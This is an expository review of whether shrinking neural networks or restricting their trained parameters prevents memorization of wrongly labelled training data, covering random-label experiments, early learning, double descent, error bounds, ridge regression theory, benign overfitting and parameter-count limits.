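# Limiting neural network capacity to prevent memorization of corrupted training data, and what it costs

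## What capacity, corruption and memorization mean

Limiting the capacity of a neural network means making it smaller, or training fewer of its parameters, so that it can fit a narrower range of functions. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and even a modest image classifier has a million or more. The classifier learns from pictures labeled by class. Some of the labels are wrong, especially where they come from web searches or crowdsourcing, and a large network will usually fit the wrong labels along with the rest. Making the network smaller might prevent this by leaving room only for patterns that many examples share.

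Textbook statistics gives some support to the idea that limiting a model's capacity keeps it from memorizing corrupted data. Whether this works for neural networks depends on the kind of corruption and on how capacity and memorization are defined.

### Kinds of corruption

A corruption is an error in the training data: a wrong label, a damaged input, or an example that somebody planted on purpose. In most experiments, the researchers add the corruptions themselves, because otherwise they wouldn't know for certain which examples are wrong.

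For symmetric label noise, the experimenter picks a share of the examples at random and gives each a label drawn evenly from the other classes, so a photograph of a deer is as likely to be labeled "cat" as "truck". Some researchers instead draw the new label from all the classes, including the right one, which matters when comparing noise percentages. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) gives the expected share of wrong labels under this second convention as ρ(N − 1)/N, where N is the number of classes and ρ is the nominal noise rate. With ten classes, "50% noise" of this sort leaves 45% of the labels wrong.

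Asymmetric label noise depends on the class. For example, cats may be mislabeled as dogs but never as trucks. In the artificial version called pair-flip, each label chosen for corruption changes to the next class in the list, so a handwritten 3 is labeled 4. Because these errors are consistent, a network could learn to label some cats as dogs without memorizing any individual image. Baygorrea and Gomes keep pair-flip noise below 50% so that the correct label remains the most frequent in its class.

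Corruption can destroy an input's content while leaving its label unchanged. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced whole images with random static of the same average brightness and variance, so static might be labeled "horse".

A planted example is one that an attacker puts in the training set to change how the network behaves. For instance, an attacker might add a few hundred photographs of trucks, each with a small white square in one corner and the label "bird". The trained network may then classify ordinary photographs normally but classify any photograph with the square as "bird". This learned link between the square and the label is a backdoor, and the square is its trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the network gives the planted output.

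### Capacity and the ways to cut it

Width is the number of units in each layer of a network, depth is the number of layers, and density is the fraction of weights that are trainable. Lowering any of them lowers capacity. Each weight joins a unit in one layer to a unit in the next, so halving the width of every layer in a deep network leaves only about a quarter of the weights. Removing layers takes away steps of computation as well as weights. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) lower density in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* by dropping a random set of weights and training the others, which leaves the number of units unchanged. They point out that this method can reach any parameter count and suits complicated architectures whose width is awkward to change.

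A network can have many parameters but train only a few of them. In the simplified networks that Xue and colleagues analyse mathematically, the first layer holds random numbers that never change, and training adjusts only a later layer. Engineers often adapt a large language model to a new task in a similar way, by freezing the original weights and training a small added set. A claim that "small" networks resist wrong labels could therefore refer to networks with few parameters in total or to networks with few trained parameters.

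The functions a network can learn depend on how it is trained as well as on its parameter count. Arpit and colleagues distinguish representational capacity, the set of functions the network can produce with some setting of its weights, from effective capacity, the set of functions a given training procedure can reach on some dataset. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) quantifies the second idea as effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples on which a procedure still gets training error down to about zero. Longer training raises this number without changing the network.

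### The random-label experiment

The modern debate goes back to an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so there was no relation between picture and label to learn. They then trained standard networks without changing the training settings. The table compares those runs with runs on the true labels, all without weight decay or image augmentation. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, and the others are fully connected networks.

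| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

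Test accuracy after training on random labels was necessarily at chance. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the original labels and altered the images. They applied one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image, then a different shuffle to each image, and finally replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise. The networks fitted all three versions. They started to converge sooner on the noise than on real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same category do.

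Zhang and colleagues then tested explicit regularization, meaning techniques added to training to reduce overfitting. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout disables randomly chosen units at each step, and data augmentation crops or recolours the images at random. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay. When it was trained on the true labels, turning off every regularizer lowered its test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. They concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". However, the small AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

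A theorem in the same paper shows that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can memorize any set of labels for n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in the experiment, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. The proof constructs the weights directly, so it doesn't guarantee that training would find them.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that networks confined to simple functions would have shown high training error on random labels. The networks tested did not, so a lack of capacity cannot explain their good results on true labels. But the experiment did not shrink the networks until they could no longer fit the labels. Attri and Guth did this in *Memorization in image classification* (2026). They trained convolutional networks at eight widths, the widest 128 times the narrowest,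 on anything from a sixteenth of CIFAR-10 to all of it, for at most 100 passes through the data. Networks over a broad range of widths could fit true labels, while random labels needed wider networks as the dataset grew. With fixed training settings, the width needed for random labels rose roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of examples, so doubling the number of examples required a network about a third wider. The exponent for true labels was between 0.2 and 0.4. Width therefore does limit how many arbitrary labels a network can fit, but the two exponents are not far apart, and their ranges overlap when batch size and learning rate grow with the dataset.

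### Early learning

Real datasets mix correct and wrong labels, and a network usually fits the correct ones faster. The first phase of training, in which the network fits mostly correct labels, is called early learning. Arpit and colleagues randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before training accuracy was high, then declined as the networks fitted the noise. Over the same period, the boundaries between classes became more intricate, with more images having a near-identical neighbour that the network put in a different class.

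In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, trained a 34-layer network, and tracked its predictions for the mislabelled pictures. For a time the network predicted the true class for many of them, but it later switched to the wrong labels.

Their explanation starts from the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the weights. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the gap between the network's prediction and the given label. At first the gaps are all similar in size, so the correctly labelled majority sets the direction. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, adds that the contributions from wrong labels are inconsistent and partly cancel. Once the network predicts the correct labels well, their gaps shrink towards zero and the mislabelled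 examples dominate what remains of the gradient. Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even in a linear classifier separating two clouds of points, so depth is not the cause. Memorization can therefore be limited by restricting training time as well as network size. Early stopping does this by ending training before the mislabelled examples dominate.

Networks do not always learn the clean labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that accuracy on the noisy labels rose first in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, and also in a three-layer network on MNIST, when each step used the whole training set. This happened both in networks with too few parameters to fit all the data and in networks with more than enough. The paper's explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient per example. Using the whole training set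 at each step cannot be the full reason, because the linear classifier of Liu and colleagues was trained the same way and still learned the clean labels first.

### Interpolation and double descent

The classical argument for a small network is the bias-variance trade-off. Bias is the error that comes from using a family of functions too limited to express the pattern in the data. Variance is the error that comes from the fitted function's sensitivity to the particular training sample, including its wrong labels. As capacity grows, bias falls and variance rises, so test error follows a U-shaped curve and the best network size is at its lowest point.

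Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that the U is only the left-hand part of a longer curve, called double descent. The right side of the U climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit every training example exactly. Beyond the threshold the network is overparameterized, and test error falls again, often below the bottom of the U. For a network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 MNIST digits, the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters (around 50 hidden units), which equals the number of examples times the number of classes. That product is only a rough guide to the threshold. For ImageNet it is about a billion, yet Inception V3 fitted nearly all the random labels with some tens of millions of parameters.

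More capacity can help even after a network fits its training data perfectly. At the threshold, roughly speaking, only one setting of the network fits the data, and forcing it to fit even a few wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. A much larger network can fit the data exactly in many ways, and training tends to settle on a smooth one. Label noise makes the problem at the threshold worse. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the width of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that test error only plateaued around the threshold with clean labels, but peaked there when they added label noise. The second descent doesn't always last. Xue and colleagues found that with enough label noise, test loss can rise again at large widths, in a final ascent.

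### Three measures of memorization

A network memorizes a training example when it fits the example's label even though the rest of the data would not have predicted it. The most direct measure is training accuracy on the wrongly labelled subset, which is the fraction of examples with experimenter-corrupted labels for which the network outputs the corrupted label. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2023) note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* that the main limitation of this measure is that finding the subset requires knowing the true labels. A network that has memorized nothing will also score slightly above zero, because some cats look like dogs and the network will call a few of them dogs whatever their labels. Baygorrea and Gomes compute this chance level from how often the network confuses each pair of classes and correct for it. The correction should matter more under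 asymmetric noise, where the wrong label is often a class easily confused with the true one.

The memorization score applies to any example, corrupted or not. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it for example i, with input x and given label y, as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\,h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in the training set}\,] - \Pr[\,h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}\,]$$

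where h is the trained network and the probability runs over the randomness of training. If networks give a photograph its label 98% of the time after training on it and 5% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.93. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, since other cats are enough to predict it. Computing this literally would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the examples, and compared the networks that had seen a given example with those that had not.

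The score can mislead when used to compare networks of different sizes. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) point out in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* that once a network fits every training example, the first term stays at 1 and only the second can change. A better network predicts more of the correct labels for examples left out of its training, so its average score drops even though it still fits every example. For a wrong label, the score rises, because a better network is less likely to predict the error when the example is left out.

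*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization in bits. It counts how many bits the trained model saves in encoding an example, then subtracts the number that a reference model of the general data distribution would save. A model that can answer "what is 2 to the power of 100?" may have stored the answer or may be able to multiply, and the subtraction is meant to distinguish the two. Purely random data has no general patterns to learn, so every bit saved is memorization, and the most bits a model can be made to store is its capacity. A random label among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 random labels in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues amount to about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes.

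### Why low test error is a different goal

Test error is separate from all of these measures, and changing a network's size can improve one of them while worsening test error, or the reverse. The networks in the table above could all memorize the training set almost completely, yet their test accuracy ranged from 50% to 86% when trained on true labels. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a large network can "absorb" wrong labels, fitting each of them while performing well on the distribution as a whole. A network too small to store any errors may also be too small to learn the task.

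Memorized errors may be harmless if only average accuracy on clean data matters, but they can still affect individual predictions. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) examined predictions in the neighbourhood of mislabelled training images. Small networks almost never predicted the wrong labels. Large ones predicted them confidently, even for slightly altered versions of the images, so they may also misclassify a new picture that resembles a mislabelled one. Backdoors created by planted examples are harder to detect, because a test set without the trigger will not reveal them.

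Preventing memorization can also keep a network from learning rare but correct examples. Feldman and Zhang inspected images with high memorization scores and found mislabelled pictures and outliers mixed with correctly labelled pictures of unusual things. If a training set contains only one photograph of a rare variety of a class, nothing else in the data confirms its label, so statistically it can look just like a mistake.

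## Theory: when a smaller network should do better on noisy labels

Theorists have argued for smaller networks on noisy data using a general bound on a classifier's error and an exact formula for a network simple enough to solve. Others have shown that very large models can sometimes fit wrong labels with little loss of accuracy on new data, and that a large model with well-chosen regularization can match or beat any smaller one. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they depend on what the theorist holds fixed as the network grows.

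### A bound on the error from noisy labels

*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization Between Representations* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) splits the gap in error between a trained classifier and the best possible classifier of any kind into two parts. The approximation error is the extra error of the best classifier that the chosen network can represent. The estimation error is the further error that comes from training on a finite, noisy dataset. A larger network has a lower approximation error but usually a higher estimation error. The paper bounds only the estimation error and treats the approximation error of deep networks as an open problem.

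Take symmetric noise first. Suppose there are K classes and the noise changes each label with probability q, choosing evenly among the other K − 1 classes. A classifier with true error rate R will disagree with the noisy labels at the rate

$$q + \left(1 - \frac{qK}{K-1}\right)R$$

The noisy label contradicts a correct prediction with probability q and matches a wrong one with probability q/(K − 1). The noise therefore adds the same constant to every classifier's measured error and multiplies the differences between classifiers by 1 − ε, where ε = qK/(K − 1), so their ranking does not change. This ε is the nominal noise rate under the other convention, which redraws labels from all K classes.

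Smaller differences take more data to detect. The sampling error in a measured error rate falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many. That is why, in the bound, N noisy examples count as only N(1 − ε)² clean ones. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with N = 50,000 and K = 10, the loss is severe at high noise:

| Labels changed (q) | ε | Effective number of examples |
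|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50,000 |
| 20% | 0.222 | 30,247 |
| 40% | 0.444 | 15,432 |
| 60% | 0.667 | 5,556 |
| 80% | 0.889 | 617 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

At 90% noise, all ten labels are equally likely for every picture, so the dataset holds no information about the classes. The theorem uses ε, but in discussing it Cheng and colleagues substitute the plain flip rate q, which would give 8,000 examples at 60% noise and 2,000 at 80%.

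The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{estimation error} \le 16\sqrt{\frac{V\log(eN/V)+\log(8/\delta)}{2N(1-\varepsilon)^2}} + \text{bias}$$

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and V is the VC dimension, a measure of capacity. For two classes, it is the size of the largest set of inputs that the network can label in every possible way. The bias is zero for symmetric noise. Capacity is in the numerator and the effective number of examples is in the denominator, so noise increases the error associated with a given capacity. If the approximation error stays the same, the best compromise moves towards a smaller network.

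However, the bound's numerical values are of little use. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. Even with 50,000 clean labels, this bound is below 1 only if V is under about 50, and with 60% of the labels changed, V must be about four or less. The networks that fitted random labels on all of CIFAR-10 presumably have a VC dimension of at least 50,000. The formula does not apply once V exceeds N, and taken literally it would start to fall as V grew. A network of that size can already produce every labelling of the training set, so a bound that counts labellings cannot rank it against a larger one.

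The same problem affects Cheng and colleagues' result about freezing part of a network. They divide the network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a linear classifier that reads the features. Training only the classifier cuts capacity sharply. By their inequality, freezing the encoder is better when 1 − ε falls below a threshold, which suggests that freezing helps when noise is high. But if N is 50,000, the full network has V = N, and the linear classifier has a V of about 5,000, the threshold is above nine. Since 1 − ε is never more than one, freezing would be better by the inequality even on perfectly clean labels. This happens because the inequality compares two very loose bounds instead of two errors. Cheng and colleagues concede that finding the best network size for a given task is hard, and the method they propose keeps the network large and adds a regularizer.

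The argument fails at an earlier step when the noise is asymmetric. With pair-flip noise at rate q, a classifier's disagreement with the noisy labels is (1 − q)R plus q times the rate at which it does not predict the next class in the list. The second term differs between classifiers and is lowest for those whose errors match the label flips. This produces the bias term in the bound, which equals q/(1 − q) times the difference between how often the trained classifier predicts the next class and how often the network's best clean classifier does. At q = 0.4, the multiplier is two thirds.

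Shrinking the network may make this bias worse. If the network can represent a perfect classifier and q is below one half, that classifier still has the lowest error on the noisy labels, so training on enough data will favour it. If the network is too small to represent it, training can only produce an imperfect classifier, and the noise can favour one that mislabels cats as dogs. Cheng and colleagues conclude only that in this case the relationship between noise and error is unclear, and that freezing the encoder may increase the error.

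### An exact formula for a simple network

Xue and colleagues avoid loose bounds by calculating the expected test error of a linear network with two layers, the first of them random and fixed. Training sets the second by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights. Each input is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. The correct label is a random linear function of the input, with variance of about 1, and the training label adds Gaussian noise to it. The formula uses these symbols:

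| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, d, p | training examples, input dimensions, units in the random first layer |
| γ = p/d | width relative to the input dimension |
| σ² | variance of the label noise |
| κ = σ²/(n/d) | noise relative to the number of examples per dimension |
| λ₀ = λ/(n/d) | ridge penalty on the same scale |

The test error on clean labels, or risk, is the sum of the squared bias, a variance that would exist even with perfect labels, and a variance due to the label noise. Theorem 3.1 gives the last of these when n, d and p all go to infinity, with γ, κ and λ₀ fixed and n/d infinite:

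$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\left(1+\gamma+2\lambda_0-A-\frac{\lambda_0(1+\gamma+\lambda_0)}{A}\right), \qquad A=\sqrt{(\gamma+\lambda_0-1)^2+4\lambda_0}$$

Without ridge regularization, λ₀ is zero, so the last fraction vanishes and A is |γ − 1|. The noise variance is then κ(γ + 1 − |γ − 1|)/2, which equals κ·min(γ, 1). It rises linearly with γ until the first layer has as many units as the input has dimensions, and then stays at κ.

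With ridge, the rise is slower and never quite stops. The next table takes λ₀ = 0.5 and κ = 1. "Signal error" is the squared bias plus the clean variance. (The paper's printed formula for the clean variance has a slip that makes it negative at some widths, and the values here use the corrected form.)

| Width γ | Signal error | Noise variance | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.604 | 0.189 | 0.793 |
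| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1.5 | 0.183 | 0.451 | 0.634 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.748 | 0.772 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.898 | 0.901 |
| infinite | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For other noise levels, the noise variance scales with κ, so it is 0.33κ, 0.75κ and 0.90κ at widths of 1, 4 and 10, and tends to κ as the width grows. Up to a width of about 1.5, widening the network removes more signal error than it adds noise variance. After that, little signal error is left to remove and the noise variance keeps growing, so the risk rises, which is the simplest form of the final ascent. An infinitely wide network has a risk of 1, no better than always predicting zero.

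The rise occurs because ridge regression learns only a fraction s/(s + λ₀) of the pattern along each direction of the input, where s measures how strongly the random features represent that direction. The part it fails to learn becomes signal error, but learning more of the pattern also means fitting more label noise. Adding units increases s while λ₀ stays the same, so the learned fraction approaches one in every direction and the network becomes less regularized.

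Once p reaches d, this network can represent every linear function of the input, so adding units is not quite the same as adding capacity. Beyond γ = 1, the risk rises only because the ridge penalty's effect weakens. With no ridge penalty, the total risk is 1 − γ + κγ up to γ = 1 and κ from there on, so no intermediate width is ever best. Xue and colleagues found it surprising that a stronger ridge penalty makes the final ascent more pronounced. In the formula, this happens because a larger λ₀ lowers the risk at intermediate widths but leaves the infinite-width limit at κ.

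The increase in risk at larger widths can also be too small to matter. With κ = 0.1 and the same λ₀, the risk reaches its minimum of 0.092 at a width of about 7, then rises only to 0.100. Since κ is the noise variance divided by the number of examples per dimension, collecting more examples with equally noisy labels lowers κ and so flattens the curve.

Theorem 3.2 extends the result to density α, the expected fraction of weights kept. Xue and colleagues add a random third layer and train the middle one, dropping each of its weights with probability 1 − α before training. The formulas then hold with λ₀/α in place of λ₀, so training half of the weights has the same effect as doubling the ridge penalty.

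In the example with κ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.5, cutting the density to a quarter at a width of 4 lowers the risk from 0.772 to 0.563. A fully dense network of width 1 trains the same number of weights as the sparse one but has a higher risk, 0.667. Wider, sparser networks do not always do better, however. When Xue and colleagues fixed the number of trained weights and set κ to 0.64, their curves were U-shaped or rose with width.

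### What the formula leaves out

Theorem 3.1 assumes that n/d is infinite while p/d is finite, so there are infinitely many examples for every trained weight. The network therefore never has enough parameters to interpolate the data, and the theorem doesn't cover networks that do. Keeping κ finite also requires the noise in each label to grow without limit as n/d does, so each label on its own carries almost no information.

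*The φ Curve* (2025) gives a formula for part of what Theorem 3.1 leaves out, the peak of double descent. For random features without ridge, and with fewer features (p) than examples (n), the noise variance is σ²p/(n − p). When p is tiny compared with n, this is about σ²p/n, which agrees with the κγ of Theorem 3.1 for widths below 1. But the variance reaches σ² when p is half of n and 9σ² when p is nine tenths of n, and it goes to infinity at p = n. Theorem 3.1 doesn't show this peak because it assumes infinite n/d.

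Xue and colleagues used simulations to check finite cases with d = 100. With λ = 0.2, the final ascent appeared at n/d ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, so it does not require more examples than dimensions. When n/d and the ridge penalty were both small, the noise variance rose and then fell as the network widened, with no final ascent. At a width of 10,000 units, the noise variance was about σ² at n/d = 0.5 and a third of that at n/d = 4. At n = d it was 10.5 times σ², and 50.2 times with a weaker penalty of 0.01. A linear network this wide behaves like ordinary regression on d inputs, so it can just fit every label when n = d.

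### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In some models, fitting wrong labels perfectly does almost no harm. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact conditions for this in linear regression with more parameters than examples. The theorem concerns the perfect fit whose parameters have the smallest sum of squares.

The answer depends on the variances of the inputs along different directions, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … . Set aside the k directions with the largest variance. Two effective ranks describe the rest:

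$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i}{\mu_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2}$$

If m remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal m. If a few directions dominate, both ranks are much smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, the label noise then adds

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

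to the test error. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* parameters from n examples. The second is the cost of fitting the noise exactly, and it shrinks as the number of weak directions grows. In a problem with 10 strong directions, a million equally weak ones and 10,000 examples, the terms are 0.001 and 0.01. The fitted parameters contain all of the noise, but it is spread over so many unimportant directions that it hardly affects a new prediction. Removing most of the weak directions would make predictions worse.

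For overfitting to be benign, the weak directions must greatly outnumber the examples. Their total variance must also be small compared with n, or the regression will fail to learn the pattern. If the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, only a narrow range of variances qualifies. For example, variances of the form 1/(kᵃ (ln(k+1))ᵇ) qualify only if a is exactly 1 and b is greater than 1. A much wider range qualifies if the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

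The proof also assumes that the correct relationship is linear. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption, the smallest interpolating solution generally does not approach the best linear predictor. The results for classification are somewhat better. Tsigler (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, analysed two classes with a constant rate of flipped labels, again assuming many weak directions. The flipped labels can change the shape of the solution considerably, but its overall behaviour stays the same.

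It is doubtful that neural networks meet such conditions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all proofs of benign overfitting in networks need the dimension to be well above the number of examples, and argues that a fixed dimension is often more realistic. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, had already studied the fixed-dimension case, sorting training procedures by where the test error ends up as the number of examples goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, tempered if it settles at a constant above that, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, rises to the error rate of random guessing.

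Their theorem covers kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between inputs and also describes certain infinitely wide networks. The type of overfitting depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall, which roughly measures how strongly the kernel prefers smooth functions. If the i-th eigenvalue falls as 1/iᵃ with a > 1, and there is no ridge penalty, the test error against noisy labels tends to aσ². The lowest achievable error is σ², so the overfitting is tempered and adds (a − 1)σ². For the kernel of a wide ReLU network on d-dimensional inputs, a is (d + 1)/d, so the added error is σ²/d. If the eigenvalues fall much faster, as with the Gaussian kernel, the overfitting is catastrophic. With any fixed positive ridge penalty, the error tends to σ².

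Mallinar and colleagues found the same split in trained networks. They reduced CIFAR-10 to animals versus vehicles, flipped some of the labels, and trained a large residual network until it fitted every label. Its test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. In their classification experiments, the plot of test error against flip rate approached a line with a slope of about one as training data increased, so flipping 10% of the labels led to roughly 10% test error. On two-digit classification of house numbers, residual networks stopped early came close to zero error at sizable noise levels, while those trained to interpolation did not.

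These results confirm that memorizing wrong labels causes a lasting increase in error, but they do not identify a smaller network as the remedy. A network too small to represent the correct function is also tempered in this scheme, because its error stays above the minimum however much data it gets. In the experiments, stopping training early removed most of the increase in error without changing the network's size.

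### Adjusting the ridge instead of the width

In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied models whose inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Each model receives only a random projection of the input, and its size is the number of dimensions in that projection. They proved that with the best ridge penalty for each size, a larger model never has a higher expected test error than a smaller one. This removes the peak of double descent and would also remove any final ascent. The proof holds for every finite number of examples and dimensions, and for every linear target.

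*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) extended this to random-feature regression on general tasks. With the best ridge penalty, adding features always lowers the test error, so infinite width is optimal. The derivation assumes the features can be treated as Gaussian, but its predictions closely matched experiments on real data.

Xue and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with nearly the same kind of model because they treat the penalty differently. In Theorem 3.1, λ₀ stays fixed as the network widens, so its effect fades. Simon and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the penalty by the number of features, and then choose the best value at each width. Choosing the best λ₀ at each width in the example with κ = 1 makes the risk fall steadily as the network widens, from 0.657 at γ = 1 to 0.599 at 1.5, 0.533 at 4 and 0.513 at 10. At infinite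 width, setting λ₀ to κγ gives a risk of κ/(1 + κ), or 0.5. With λ₀ fixed at 0.5, the lowest risk that narrowing could achieve was 0.634.

In this model, a smaller network helps only by compensating for regularization that is too weak. This is useful in practice because practitioners often use the same weight decay for every network size. To choose the right penalty, they need labels for comparing candidates. Symmetric noise in those labels preserves the ranking of classifiers, but asymmetric noise may lead them to choose the wrong penalty or width.

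The guarantee is weaker beyond these solvable models. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, with a range of weight-decay settings. Test error showed double descent when weight decay was too low, but it fell almost steadily as width increased when they used the best setting for each width. No single setting was best for all widths. They added no label noise, so the experiment did not test for the final ascent.

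The best penalty may be very small. Simon and colleagues proved that on many tasks with power-law structure, a near-optimal predictor must have a training error far below its test error. They found such structure in standard image datasets. They note that this cannot be true of every task, since fitting pure noise only does harm.

Some constraints limit memorization more precisely than a smaller width or a larger penalty. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* includes networks that apply the same first-layer weights to both numbers in an arithmetic problem. These networks must give the same answer when the numbers swap places, so they cannot memorize random labels that differ between the two orders. Their test accuracy did not rise steadily with size, and the paper suggests that adjusting regularization may help them more than adding capacity.

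### Networks that learn their own features

The models so far keep the first layer fixed, but in real networks every layer is trained. Theory for networks trained this way is recent, and most of it predicts that wider networks do better, though under conditions that limit how far the results apply.

In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) used approximations from statistical physics to follow two-layer networks through training on noisy data. When the initial weights are small, the network first learns the few directions of the input that determine the label, and training and test error fall together. Test error then stays roughly level for a long period. The network begins to fit the noise only when training time becomes comparable to the number of hidden units. Test error then rises, and the network eventually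 loses the features it had learned.

A wider network therefore overfits later, which leaves more time to stop training. But the analysis keeps the ratio of examples to weights fixed, so the wider network also has more data. It does not compare two widths on the same noisy dataset.

*TPV* (2025) derives how much small random errors in the training targets change a trained network's predictions. The effect grows with 1/s², where the values s measure how strongly the network's outputs on the training examples respond to changes in its weights. Near the interpolation threshold, some of these values are close to zero, so the network greatly amplifies the noise. Widening an overparameterized network keeps them away from zero. In the paper's experiments, wider networks had both lower variance due to noise and lower error on clean test data. Theorem 3.1 gives the opposite result, but both can be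 right because the theorem describes networks that are far from able to interpolate. The noise in these experiments was also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.1, which is a milder corruption than a wrong class label, such as "truck" for a picture of a deer.

A network's width can affect training as well as overfitting. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, studied networks whose units square their inputs. Training reaches the best solution available under the penalty when the network is above a certain width, but can get stuck at a higher loss when it is below that width. A smaller network may therefore do worse than its capacity alone would suggest. Their analysis rests partly on simplifications that they checked numerically but did not prove.

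One recent bound on error grows with network width. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a ReLU network chosen at random from all those that fit the training labels, including the corrupted ones. This network still generalizes if a much smaller one could represent the correct function. When a constant fraction of the labels is corrupt, the bound on its error is of the order of that fraction times the width, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network 100 units wide with 1% of its labels corrupted, the bound is already of order one, so it guarantees little at ordinary widths. Because it is only an upper bound, it does not show that wider networks do worse.

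## Storage: how many parameters wrong labels take up

A small enough network cannot store the wrong labels, however long it trains. How small it must be depends on how much information the wrong labels contain and how much a network can store in each parameter. Theorists have worked out the fewest parameters that could in principle store the wrong labels. Experimenters have measured how much trained networks store, and two recent measurements differ almost fivefold.

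### The fewest parameters that can fit any labels

A simple count gives a lower limit. Suppose a network has P parameters and a computer keeps each in b bits. The parameters can then take at most 2^(Pb) combinations of values. N examples in C classes can carry C^N different sets of labels, and each set needs at least one combination of its own, so

$$P\,b \ge N\log_2 C$$

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the right-hand side is about 166,000 bits. At 32 bits per parameter, a network needs at least 5,200 parameters to be able to fit every possible labelling, though that many may not be enough.

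Researchers prove that a network can fit a dataset by constructing its weights explicitly. Zhang and colleagues, for example, constructed a two-layer network that fits n examples in d dimensions with 2n + d weights. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) showed in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* that a deeper network can also fit n examples with a number of parameters proportional to n. With three layers, about √n hidden units are enough for most datasets, because connecting two layers of √n units already gives n adjustable weights.

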